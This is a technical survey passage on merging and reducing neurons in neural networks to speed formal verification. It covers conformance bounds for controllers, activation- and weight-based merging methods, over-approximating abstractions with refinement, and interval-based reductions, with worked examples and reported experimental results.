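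Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore use a condition with two constants. Controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, ε)-conformant if

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

for all states x₁ and x₂ in the region of interest, where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Setting x₁ = x₂ shows that this implies ε-closeness. Conversely, two ε-close controllers are (L, ε)-conformant if one of them has Lipschitz constant L.

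Suppose that the physical system is linear, so that the next state is Ax + Bu for state x and action u. Let Δₖ be the distance between the states of the two systems after k steps from the same starting point. The actions differ by at most LΔₖ₋₁ + ε, and therefore

Δₖ ≤ ‖A‖Δₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖(LΔₖ₋₁ + ε) = hΔₖ₋₁ + ‖B‖ε, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

where ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector. Unrolling this gives

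Δₖ ≤ ‖B‖ε(1 − hᵏ) / (1 − h)

or k‖B‖ε if h = 1. This is the same geometric series as for the layers of a network, with time steps in place of layers. If h is below 1, the deviation never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − h), however long the system runs. If h is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

Habeeb and colleagues checked the condition with an existing verifier, nnenum. They built a combined network that takes two states as input and outputs the distance between the states and the distance between the actions. The network can compute these distances because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The verifier then searches for a pair of states that violates the inequality. The number of inputs doubles because the search covers pairs of states instead of single states.

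Their main test case is a rocket landing, with the rocket's height and speed as the state and its thrust as the action. They trained five controllers with two to six hidden layers and compared every pair. When two controllers were not conformant, nnenum usually found a counterexample within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time grew with network size. On eight pairs of smaller aircraft-collision networks, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, every check took less than a second.

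They also compared the bound with simulations of two versions of the rocket's dynamics. With L = 1 and ε = 2, the results of the formula are:

| dynamics | h | bound after 10 steps | bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖ = 1.001, ‖B‖ = 0.1 | 1.101 | 3.20 | about 30,000 |
| ‖A‖ = 0.801, ‖B‖ = 0.1 | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

The simulated deviations were always below the bound, and the gap was larger for the dynamics with h above 1. One step lasts a thousandth of a second, so 100 steps cover only a tenth of a second of flight. The bound for the first version is therefore useful only for a very short time.

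The intended use is to carry a safety proof over to an updated controller. If the old system stays at least α away from every unsafe state for k steps, and the bound on Δₖ is below α at each step, the new system is also safe for those k steps. Proofs without a time limit need dynamics that shrink differences between states. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stability property of this kind for systems with random disturbances, and uses it to relate a noisy system to its noise-free version. Its examples regulate the temperature in buildings of up to 14 rooms, where such an assumption is plausible.

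In *Bisimulation-based reduction of neural network controllers* (IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, December 2025), Gupta and Prabhakar study how to reduce the controllers themselves. The two kinds of error growth combine in a reduced controller, because the layers determine how large ε is and the feedback loop determines how ε affects the physical system. In the second version of the rocket, an error of ε in the thrust can never move the state by more than about 1.01ε. In the first, the bound after 100 steps is about 15,000ε, which would guarantee almost nothing even for an accurate reduced controller.

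## Merging by weights or by activations: how much networks shrink

NN-bisimulation compares neurons by their weights and biases. Chau and colleagues call similarity in these parameters syntactic and contrast it with semantic similarity, which depends on what neurons compute on actual inputs. To measure semantic similarity, we run sample inputs, usually taken from the training data, through the network and record each neuron's activation (its value after the activation function) on every sample. Two neurons are semantically similar if their vectors of recorded activations are close.

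Activations can reveal redundancy that weights hide. For example, NN-bisimulation cannot merge the second-layer neurons q and q′ described earlier, which are equal on every input, but any sample gives them identical vectors. The trouble is that identical vectors prove nothing about other inputs. Take

r = ReLU(x)

s = ReLU(2x)

y = r + s

If the sample consists of −1 and 0, both neurons have the vector (0, 0). Merging them gives y = 2r, which is correct on the sample, but at x = 0.1 it gives 0.2 instead of 0.3. A larger sample would separate these two neurons, but a merged network can always differ from the original between sample points. Weights determine a neuron's value everywhere, so an exact syntactic match holds for every input, and an approximate match allows an error bound for a whole region.

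However, comparing weights also counts differences that may never matter in practice. The digit images in MNIST are always black near the edges. If black is encoded as 0, the weights from those pixels keep their random starting values during ordinary gradient training, unless the training also shrinks all weights. Two neurons can then respond almost identically to every digit and still have different weights. This difference is irrelevant for classifying digits, but in a robustness query every pixel may change by ε, and then these weights do affect the result.

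### DeepAbstract: one representative per cluster

*DeepAbstract* merges neurons by their activations, one layer at a time:

1. Record the activation vector of every neuron in the layer.
2. Group the vectors into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that tries to make the squared distances within clusters small.
3. In each cluster, keep the neuron closest to the cluster's mean, with its incoming weights unchanged.
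4. Add the outgoing weights of the other members to those of the representative, and delete the other members.

A binary search looks for a small k that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold.

The experiments used fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. With six hidden layers, the method removed 5.7% of the neurons at 50 neurons per layer, 30.2% at 200 and 61.7% at 1,000. Extra depth made little difference. When accuracy was allowed to fall to about 95%, the last three hidden layers shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. Much of the reduction in wide networks therefore probably came from removing neurons that the task didn't need.

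Merging also made verification faster. DeepPoly, a verifier that computes bounds for each neuron layer by layer, did not finish within an hour on the network with 1,000 neurons per layer. On the reduced network it took less than 21 minutes, after about three and a half minutes of clustering. The verification result applies only to the reduced network, so that network would have to replace the original in use.

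*DeepAbstract* also tries to carry proofs back to the original. Let ε be the largest distance between the activation vector of a cluster member and that of its representative. The method widens DeepPoly's bounds for the representative by ε before computing the next layer's bounds. For 200 images and a network with six layers of 300 neurons, the results included:

| neurons removed | images reported as verified for the original | time |
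|---|---|---|
| none (direct verification) | 197 | 48 min |
| 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the reduced network, but the widened bounds were too loose to prove anything about the original network.

More seriously, the proof assumes that widening by ε covers every member of a cluster throughout the input region, but ε measures differences only on the sample. In the small network above, suppose the sample is x = 0 and the region is −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1. Then ε = 0, and the widened upper bound for y is 2 · 0.1 = 0.2, but y reaches 0.3 in the original network. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the 195 images don't have a proof for the original network. The bounds may often be right in practice, since ε adds up squared differences over all samples and is usually larger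 than any single difference. But a sound reduction has to bound the difference over the whole region.

### Replacing a neuron by a combination of others

Chau and colleagues extended this approach in 2023 with a tool called LiNNA. Instead of assigning each neuron to one representative, LiNNA keeps a set of neurons in each layer, called the basis, and approximates every other neuron by a linear combination of them. If neuron i has approximately the value Σ αⱼ v(j), where j runs over the basis, LiNNA deletes i and changes the outgoing weights of each basis neuron to

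W(j, s′) + αⱼ · W(i, s′)

for every neuron s′ in the next layer. For example, suppose a layer computes ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). On the inputs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), their vectors are (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (3, 4, 2). No two are close, so clustering would find little to merge, but the third is exactly twice the first plus the second. As with the linear combinations discussed earlier, the replacement is wrong when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

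Orthogonal projection finds the coefficients. If the columns of a matrix A are the activation vectors of the basis and z is the vector of the neuron to replace, the coefficients with the smallest squared error are

α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

Choosing the best basis of a given size is NP-complete, so LiNNA uses one of two shortcuts. The greedy version repeatedly tries removing each neuron in every layer and removes the one whose removal causes the smallest projection error. The faster version keeps the neurons whose activations vary most over the sample.

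### The first implementation of δ-bisimulation

Chau and colleagues also wrote the first implementation of δ-bisimulation and compared it with LiNNA and DeepAbstract. They trained fully connected classifiers on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothes) and on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks ranged from three to eleven hidden layers and from 50 to 500 neurons per layer, while one CIFAR-10 network had three layers of 2,500. After each reduction, with no retraining, they measured accuracy on test images that neither training nor reduction had used. Median times on a computer with an Intel i7 processor, in seconds, were:

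| method | 3 layers of 100 | 7 layers of 100 | 4 layers of 200 | 4 layers of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-bisimulation | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| LiNNA, by variance | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| LiNNA, greedy | 56 | 230 | – | – |
| DeepAbstract | 187 | 2,419 | – | – |

On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA kept the highest accuracy at every reduction rate, followed by DeepAbstract and then δ-bisimulation. The gap was widest at high reduction rates. On MNIST networks with four hidden layers of 400 or more neurons, the variance-based version of LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for δ-bisimulation. With 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA leaves about 320 of the 1,600 hidden neurons, while δ-bisimulation leaves about 720.

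The other datasets gave the same ranking but smaller reductions. On a FashionMNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, accuracy under δ-bisimulation already fell rapidly at a reduction of 40%, while LiNNA held it steady up to 60%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had no such plateau under either version of LiNNA. Chau and colleagues suspect this is because CIFAR-10 is harder for fully connected networks, which leaves them with less redundancy.

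LiNNA differs from δ-bisimulation by using activations and by linearly combining several neurons. An experiment on a network with five layers of 100 neurons separates these effects. DeepAbstract, which uses activations but only one representative per cluster, did better than both weight-based methods, δ-bisimulation and a version of LiNNA that used weights. That version beat δ-bisimulation only at high reduction rates and was worse at low ones. The activations therefore seem to account for more of LiNNA's advantage than the linear combinations do.

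### Single weights instead of pre-sums

These experiments do not fully test Prabhakar's relation, which compares pre-sums. Chau and colleagues instead took the distance between two neurons to be the largest difference between their biases or between any two corresponding incoming weights. They clustered neurons by this distance and kept a random member of each cluster.

For exact matching, comparing single weights is stricter than comparing pre-sums. Neurons with incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the same class have equal pre-sums, but their distance in this implementation is 1. With a tolerance, passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) differ by 0.1 each, but their pre-sums differ by 0.2.

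In the first hidden layer, the two tests agree because every input has its own class. In later layers, a program could get pre-sums by merging the previous layer and then comparing the updated weights, but the published description doesn't include this step. The 55% figure therefore measures a simplified δ-bisimulation. Pre-sums and a better choice of representative might improve it, though they wouldn't remove the effect of irrelevant weights in the first layer.

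### Measured errors and refinement

If each layer amplifies errors by a factor of 10 and each replacement is accurate to 0.01, LiNNA's geometric error bound after three hidden layers is about 111. The bound can also miss errors, because it adds up a replacement's coefficients before taking the absolute value. Coefficients of 5 and −5 cancel in that sum, but if one basis neuron is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the replacement is off by 0.1.

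The measured errors were far smaller. Chau and colleagues divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the sample. When they reduced the network with three layers of 100 neurons by 30%, the geometric mean of this ratio over 100 test images was very small for each neuron, and even after a 90% reduction it was below 0.3 in all cases but one. But the largest ratios were sometimes above 1, and they rose steadily as the network shrank. The geometric mean can stay low despite these rare large errors, which can break a safety proof.

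When the reduced network misclassifies an input that the original handles differently, LiNNA can restore some of the deleted neurons. Chau and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them on networks that had lost half their neurons, using 1,000 such inputs for each network:

- Restoring the neuron with the largest error on the input took less than a second per input on average.
- Using the gradient to estimate which neuron matters most for the output took about a second.
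- Trying out every deleted neuron took about four seconds but needed the fewest restorations, with a median of one or two.

Removing too many neurons and then restoring some can also work better than removing fewer in the first place. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, reducing by an extra ten percentage points and then restoring the neurons with the largest errors gave higher accuracy than reducing directly to the same size. Chau and colleagues suggest that restoration can focus on the inputs that matter, whereas the first reduction treats all sampled inputs alike.

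None of these experiments ran a verifier on LiNNA's networks, so the 80% says nothing directly about verification time.

### Weights for choosing, activations for rebuilding

More recent work no longer treats weights and activations as competing options. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (October 2026), Kuniya and Ohkubo tested the two separately for choosing which neurons to merge and for building the merged neuron. They used fully connected classifiers with 1,024 sigmoid neurons per hidden layer and repeated each experiment on ten networks.

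The method builds a merged neuron from an average of its members' activations. Because the sigmoid function is invertible, one can compute the input sum that would produce this average. If two members have activations 0.2 and 0.4 on some input and count equally, the target is 0.3, which requires a sum of ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. Doing this for 10,000 training images gives a least-squares problem, whose solution is the merged neuron's incoming weights and bias. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the members' outgoing weights.

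On MNIST, the most accurate combination chose clusters by weights and rebuilt the merged neurons from activations. At high compression, clustering by weights did better than clustering by activations. FashionMNIST showed the same trend, though less clearly. Random inputs in place of training images still worked well for rebuilding neurons but badly for choosing clusters. Activations are therefore not always the better basis for choosing which neurons to merge, though this doesn't contradict the results for LiNNA, which used activations for both steps.

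The weight-based clustering included outgoing weights, which NN-bisimulation ignores. Outgoing weights matter for approximate mergers because errors can cancel when they are equal, as with the midpoint weight of 0.9 earlier. Kuniya and Ohkubo did not test other activation functions, and their method does not apply directly to ReLU because ReLU has no inverse.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) simplifies ReLU networks that are embedded in optimisation problems. Each ReLU neuron adds an on-or-off variable to the problem, much like the choice on which a verifier splits, and these variables make exact analysis slow. The method removes neurons that are almost always inactive on a set of probe inputs, merges neurons that tend to switch on together, and makes neurons that are almost always active linear. In a chemical engineering problem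 with three networks, it cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. Because the changes are approximate, a property proved for the reduced network may not hold for the original.

### Transformers and language models

Similar mergers have been measured on much larger models, but only as compression. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, cluster neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights and replace each cluster by its average, which they call folding. They applied it to LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The score is an average over four question-answering and reasoning tests. At a compression of 20%, the results were:

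| method | uses data | perplexity | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | – | 5.68 | 65.55 |
| removing the smallest weights | no | 36,136 | 35.36 |
| folding | no | 13.33 | 50.17 |
| folding, then retraining the normalisation layers | yes | 8.95 | 55.33 |
| FLAP, a pruning method | yes | 6.87 | 61.79 |

The best methods that use data lose much less than folding does, although Wang and colleagues describe folding as comparable to methods that use data. Folding is clearly better than simple pruning, which removes weights without compensating for them.

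In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this advantage over pruning on most of the more than 1,000 trained networks they tested, including vision transformers. They also trained small language models with 60 million parameters. In one typical case, merging 20% of the units in the feed-forward blocks raised perplexity from 29.6 to 47.0, and merging half of them raised it to 208. Pruning the same fractions raised it to 54.5 and 361. The 80% reduction on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to how much language models can be shrunk.

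Other methods for large models resemble LiNNA. *GRAIL* (2026) uses regression to reconstruct the original activations from those of the compressed layer, and builds the correction into the next layer's weights. *MoDeGPT* (2024) compresses feed-forward blocks using correlations between activations. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) merges whole feed-forward blocks instead of single neurons. This removed over 21% of a vision transformer's parameters while keeping 99% of its performance.

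These experiments measure average performance, not whether a property holds on every input in a region. No one seems to have published measurements of NN-bisimulation or its δ-version on transformers, and Prabhakar's definition does not cover their attention layers.

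## Reductions that over-approximate the original network

A reduced network can help prove that the original is safe even if the two compute different functions, as long as the reduced network's possible outputs on each input in question include the original's output. For example, if no output of this over-approximating network exceeds 2.5 on those inputs, then no output of the original does either.

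If the reduced network satisfies the property, so does the original. But if the verifier finds an input on which the reduced network violates the property, the original may still satisfy it there. Running the original on that input takes very little computation and shows whether it also violates the property. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the next step is to try a less coarse reduction.

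### Simulation, the one-way version of bisimulation

In a system without probabilities, a relation R between states is a simulation if, whenever s R t, the two states have the same labels and for every move from s to a state s′, t can move to some t′ with s′ R t′. A bisimulation is a simulation in both directions. A system that simulates another has all of the other's behaviours and possibly more, so if it has no unsafe behaviours, neither does the other.

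We can apply this idea to a network by treating the values of one layer as a state and the computation of the next layer as a step. An ordinary network has exactly one step from each state, but an over-approximating network can have many because its weights or biases can be intervals.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons and replaces their weights with intervals. For any partition of the hidden ReLU neurons, the edge from class C to class D gets the interval from |C| · w_min to |C| · w_max, where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest single weights from C to D. The factor |C| is needed because the merged neuron stands for |C| values that the original network adds up. The intervals can be loose even where an exact merger exists. If two neurons in D have incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the two neurons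 in C, the interval is [2, 6], while NN-bisimulation gives exactly 4. In a test on an ACAS Xu network, the optimisation solver Gurobi did not finish on the original network but did on the networks reduced using random partitions. With the coarsest partitions, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons shared a class.

The proof is a simulation argument that works backwards through the layers. A set of class values matches a layer of the original network if each value lies between the smallest and largest values in its class. Whenever the original moves from v to v′, the interval network can reach every set of class values that matches v′ from some set that matches v. The average over each class provides suitable starting values. Repeating this step from the output back to the input gives a run of the interval network with the same input and output as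 the original.

Averages work here because ReLU values are never negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal expect the method to extend directly to other activation functions, but it fails for tanh. Take

a = tanh(x)

b = tanh(−x)

c = tanh(a)

d = tanh(b)

y = c − d

If we merge only a and b, the weights from the merged neuron to c and d both become [0, 2]. In the interval network, c and d then cannot have opposite signs, so y stays below tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, but the original network gives y ≈ 1.28 at x = 1.

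### Splitting neurons into four types

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) avoids intervals by bounding the output from one side only. It covers ReLU networks with a single output y and properties of the form y ≤ c. Many other properties can be converted to this form by adding a few neurons. For example, to check whether y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃, one can add the output ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃), which is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of them. The reduced network N̄ then only has to satisfy N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x.

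Merging neurons usually raises some values and lowers others, so the method first has to separate neurons according to which direction is safe. It does this in two steps:

1. Replace each hidden neuron by two copies with the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Work back from the output, splitting each copy again so that all the neurons it feeds affect the output in the same direction.

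Every hidden neuron is now of one of four types:

| outgoing weights | raising the neurons it feeds | raising the neuron itself | incoming weight after a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | raises the output | raises the output | maximum |
| negative | lowers the output | raises the output | maximum |
| positive | lowers the output | lowers the output | minimum |
| negative | raises the output | lowers the output | minimum |

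The splitting leaves the input-output function unchanged but can make the network four times as large, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons can grow to as many as 1,200. After that, any two neurons of the same type in the same layer can merge. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the two originals' weights, and each incoming weight is their maximum or minimum, as in the last column. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer.

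Taking the maximum weight gives the merged neuron a value at least as large as each member's if the incoming values are not negative. ReLU ensures that they aren't, except in the first hidden layer, which reads the inputs directly. Elboher and colleagues state the result for every input, but it can fail for negative ones. In the network y = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x), merging the two neurons gives 2 · ReLU(−x). At x = −1 this is 2, while the original gives 3. If the input region is bounded, shifting the inputs to make them non-negative and adjusting the biases to match solves the problem.

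### A spurious counterexample and its repair

The following network takes its incoming weights from an example by Elboher and colleagues:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

y = 4v₁ + 4v₂ + 4v₃

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that we want to prove y ≤ 40. All three neurons are of the first type, so they can all merge. The largest weight from x₁ is 4, the largest from x₂ is −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 12:

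ȳ = 12 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

This reaches 48 at the input (1, 0), so a verifier may report (1, 0) as a counterexample. The original network outputs 4 · (1 + 4 + 2) = 28 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

The refinement step now has to choose a neuron to separate from the merged one. For each original neuron and each of its incoming edges, the method multiplies the change in weight by the change in the neuron's value on the counterexample. The merged neuron has the value 4. For v₁, the edge from x₁ gives |1 − 4| · |1 − 4| = 9. The largest product is 4 for v₃ and 0 for v₂, so v₁ becomes a separate neuron again:

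ȳ = 4 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

The maximum is now 4 + 32 = 36, which proves the property with two hidden neurons instead of three.

Separating v₂ would have given a better bound of 32. Its score is 0 because the merged neuron has exactly the weights of v₂, but those large weights also make the merged neuron overestimate v₁ and v₃. A poor choice can add extra rounds but can't make the method unsound. Each refinement adds a neuron, so in the worst case the process ends with the fully split network, which is equivalent to the original.

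This loop is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes as a common part of model checkers. In a small example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), one round of refinement lowers the reduced network's output on the input (3, 1) from 6 to 1, closer to the original network's −6.

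### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with the verifier Marabou and allowed 20 hours per query. The times below are medians over the queries that both versions solved:

| queries | solved by Marabou alone | solved with merging | median time alone | median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (two properties on 45 networks) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

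Merging made verification much faster in both experiments, but it left 88 more robustness queries unsolved than verification without merging. The networks that finally settled the robustness queries had 104 neurons on average, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in an original network. In the first experiment, the final networks averaged 385 neurons, so they were larger than the originals but still easier to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest that this is because many neurons remained merged.

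They also tried starting more carefully, by merging the neurons with the most similar incoming weights first and stopping as soon as the reduced network violated the property on one of a set of sample inputs. Merging everything at once and then refining was almost always faster, probably because its first queries were so easy.

These times are now of historical interest, because the best tools in the 2026 competition settled ACAS Xu so quickly. Spurious counterexamples are still a problem for modern verifiers, because relaxing a ReLU unit also over-approximates the network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* distinguishes structural refinement, which changes the network, from dataflow refinement, which keeps the network and tightens the analysis of its values. The leading complete verifiers mostly use dataflow refinement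 in the form of branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the state of the art for refining approximations.

### Merging neurons that barely vary on the input set

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, build the reduced network for one particular input set, while the verifier is working through the layers. (The journal version appeared in 2025.) For each hidden layer, the method does the following:

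1. Compute an interval for every neuron from the bounds on the layer before.
2. Collect neurons whose intervals all lie within δ of some common value.
3. Remove these neurons, multiply their intervals by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the biases of the next layer.

For example, suppose two sigmoid neurons have values in [0.98, 0.99] and [0.97, 0.99] and send weights 2 and −1 to a neuron with bias 0.5. Their joint contribution lies between 1.96 − 0.99 = 0.97 and 1.98 − 0.97 = 1.01, so the receiving neuron gets the interval bias [1.47, 1.51] and loses two incoming edges. Because the intervals cover the whole input set, this bound is sound, unlike the one in DeepAbstract, which relies on sampled activations. The method also works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

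The error of the interval method depends on how much each merged neuron varies, because each neuron's own interval goes into the bias. It doesn't depend on how similar the neurons are, although Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging similar neurons. For example, two copies of ReLU(x) on 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 with outgoing weights 1 and −1 always contribute 0 in total. NN-bisimulation merges them without error, but the interval method would replace them with a bias between −1 and 1.

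The common values in step 2 can be those at which the activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. Alternatively, the method takes them from the centres of the neurons' intervals. Using the centres works better for convolutional networks on images, where neighbouring pixels often have similar colours that are neither very dark nor very bright.

The method chooses δ automatically. It starts with a very small target for the share of neurons to keep and finds a matching δ by binary search. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property, it raises the target and tries again, up to the full network.

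### How much the bounds allow networks to shrink

With pixel changes of up to 0.01 and δ = 0.01, three MNIST classifiers with layers of 256 neurons kept only 5% to 15% of their neurons on average, and the reduced networks were still good enough to verify every image. A second experiment varied δ for two networks with six layers of 200 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.005. The percentages of images are relative to those that the original network could verify:

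| δ | sigmoid: neurons kept | sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51.5% | 100% | 56.1% | 100% |

For the ReLU network, δ has little effect on the reduced network's size because most of the removed neurons are inactive on the whole input set. Removing them causes no error, but the verifier still needs just as many splits, so the only benefit is that it propagates fewer values between layers.

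The input set matters more. With δ = 0.01 and pixel changes of at most 0.001, both networks kept about 28% of their neurons and all images remained verifiable.

Verification time fell roughly in line with the number of neurons. On a convolutional MNIST network, the method also compressed the input, from 784 pixels to 28 values on average, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. ACAS Xu networks shrank less, keeping 61% of their neurons, and the time for one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time spent on the reduction. According to Ladner and Althoff, an earlier method with interval weights had reduced these networks to 10 neurons in total, but its output ranges, with radii of up to 10¹⁷, were too wide to prove anything.

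All these comparisons are with the same verifier, CORA, run on the unreduced network. They don't show whether reduction would also speed up the verifiers that won recent competitions. Ladner and Althoff argue that it could, since branch and bound can run on the reduced network too.

### Proofs that an independent program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes contain bugs. Some therefore produce a proof that a simpler program can check, but these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to write the proof for the reduced network instead, and to extend it to the original with a second proof:

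- The first part shows that the reduced network satisfies the property. Marabou can already produce such proofs for ordinary networks. To handle an interval bias, it can replace one equation by two inequalities, or treat the bias as an extra input with a limited range.
- The second part shows that the reduced network over-approximates the original. It goes through the layers and confirms that the remaining weights are copied correctly and that each interval bias equals the removed neurons' intervals multiplied by their weights.

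The second part is easy to check because it needs only interval arithmetic, which the checker can carry out exactly to rule out rounding errors. To avoid wasted work, the algorithm produces the proofs only after refining the network until an ordinary verifier can prove the property.

This paper describes work in progress and has no experiments. Smaller networks should give smaller proofs, but nobody seems to have measured how much smaller they are with this method. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) instead try to shrink the proofs directly in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*.

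### Explanations with a guarantee

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses the reduction of Ladner and Althoff to explain a classifier's decisions. A set of input features, such as pixels, is a sufficient explanation if fixing these features guarantees the same class however the others vary within a given radius. It is minimal if no feature can be left out.

The standard search starts with all features and tries to release them one at a time. Each attempt is a verification query, so an image with hundreds of pixels needs hundreds of queries. Bassan and colleagues run each query on a reduced network first. If the remaining features are sufficient for the reduced network, they are also sufficient for the original, so the feature can be released. Otherwise, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If the class changes, the feature has to stay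 in the explanation. If the counterexample is spurious, the method enlarges the reduced network and repeats the query.

They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images (GTSRB). The last two columns give the average number of features left in the explanation when the search had to stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively:

| images | time, original only | time with reduction | features left, original only | features left, with reduction |
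|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Changing the network's size during the search was important. On MNIST, the best result with a fixed size was 286 features, for networks that kept half of their neurons. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods without proofs, did much worse on correctness. At most 25% of their explanations were sufficient on any of the three datasets, although Anchors took about a second or less per image.

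### What has to be recomputed

A quotient by NN-bisimulation depends only on the network, so a new input or property never requires a new one. Most over-approximating networks are tied to something more specific:

| reduction | depends on | remains valid for |
|---|---|---|
| NN-bisimulation | the network | all inputs and properties |
| interval weights | the network and a chosen partition | all inputs and properties |
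| maximum and minimum weights | also the output to bound, and whether from above or below | all non-negative inputs and any threshold for that output |
| interval biases | also the input set | any subset of that input set, and any property |

A reduced network still over-approximates the original when the property's threshold changes, but it may be too coarse to prove the property at a stricter threshold. Elboher and colleagues' method then has to refine it further. Verifying a property of a different output requires classifying the neurons again.

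The dependence on the input set matters most for robustness, where each image has its own region. Verifying 1,000 images with Ladner and Althoff's method takes 1,000 reductions, and the search for explanations requires new reductions as it releases more features. Each reduction takes little computation, since it uses only interval arithmetic. Some reductions can also be reused. In the ACAS Xu experiment, the verifier reduced the network once and used the result for all the smaller regions into which it split the input set. In a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), Ladner and Althoff reduced the controller for a region around the aircraft's state at four seconds. The reduced controller could then replace the original in the 60% of remaining steps where the possible states stayed within that region.

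In return, these methods, like compression for a restricted domain, can use facts that hold only near a given input, such as the fact that a neuron's output hardly changes there. An exact quotient cannot use such facts, but the two kinds of reduction can be combined. The quotient has the same input-output function as the original, so any network that over-approximates the quotient also over-approximates the original. A verifier can therefore compute the quotient once and reduce it further for each query.

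## What a reduced network preserves

An exact quotient computes the same function as the original network, provided that each input and output neuron has its own class. Everything that depends only on this function is therefore the same for both networks, but some facts about single neurons and weights are lost. The earlier network with incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, 2) illustrates most of these gains and losses. Its first hidden layer has two copies, a and b, of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), along with e = ReLU(x₂). The rest is

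c = ReLU(a + 3b − e)

d = ReLU(2a + 2b − e)

y = 2c − d

The quotient merges a and b into p, and c and d into q = ReLU(4p − e), which is also its output.

### Properties of the function

Elboher and colleagues write a verification query as a set P of inputs and a set Q of undesired outputs, and ask whether any input in P has an output in Q. The answer depends only on the network's inputs and outputs, so it is the same for the quotient. Any counterexample the verifier finds on the quotient is also a counterexample for the original. The quotient also preserves the output range on any input region, the robustness radius of an input (the largest distance within which no change alters the network's decision), and properties that compare several runs, such as whether the output can ever fall when x₁ rises.

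Equal functions also have equal derivatives. Near (0.9, 0.4), both networks compute y = 4x₁ − 5x₂, so the gradient with respect to the input is (4, −5). A search for adversarial inputs that follows this gradient therefore moves in the same direction on both networks.

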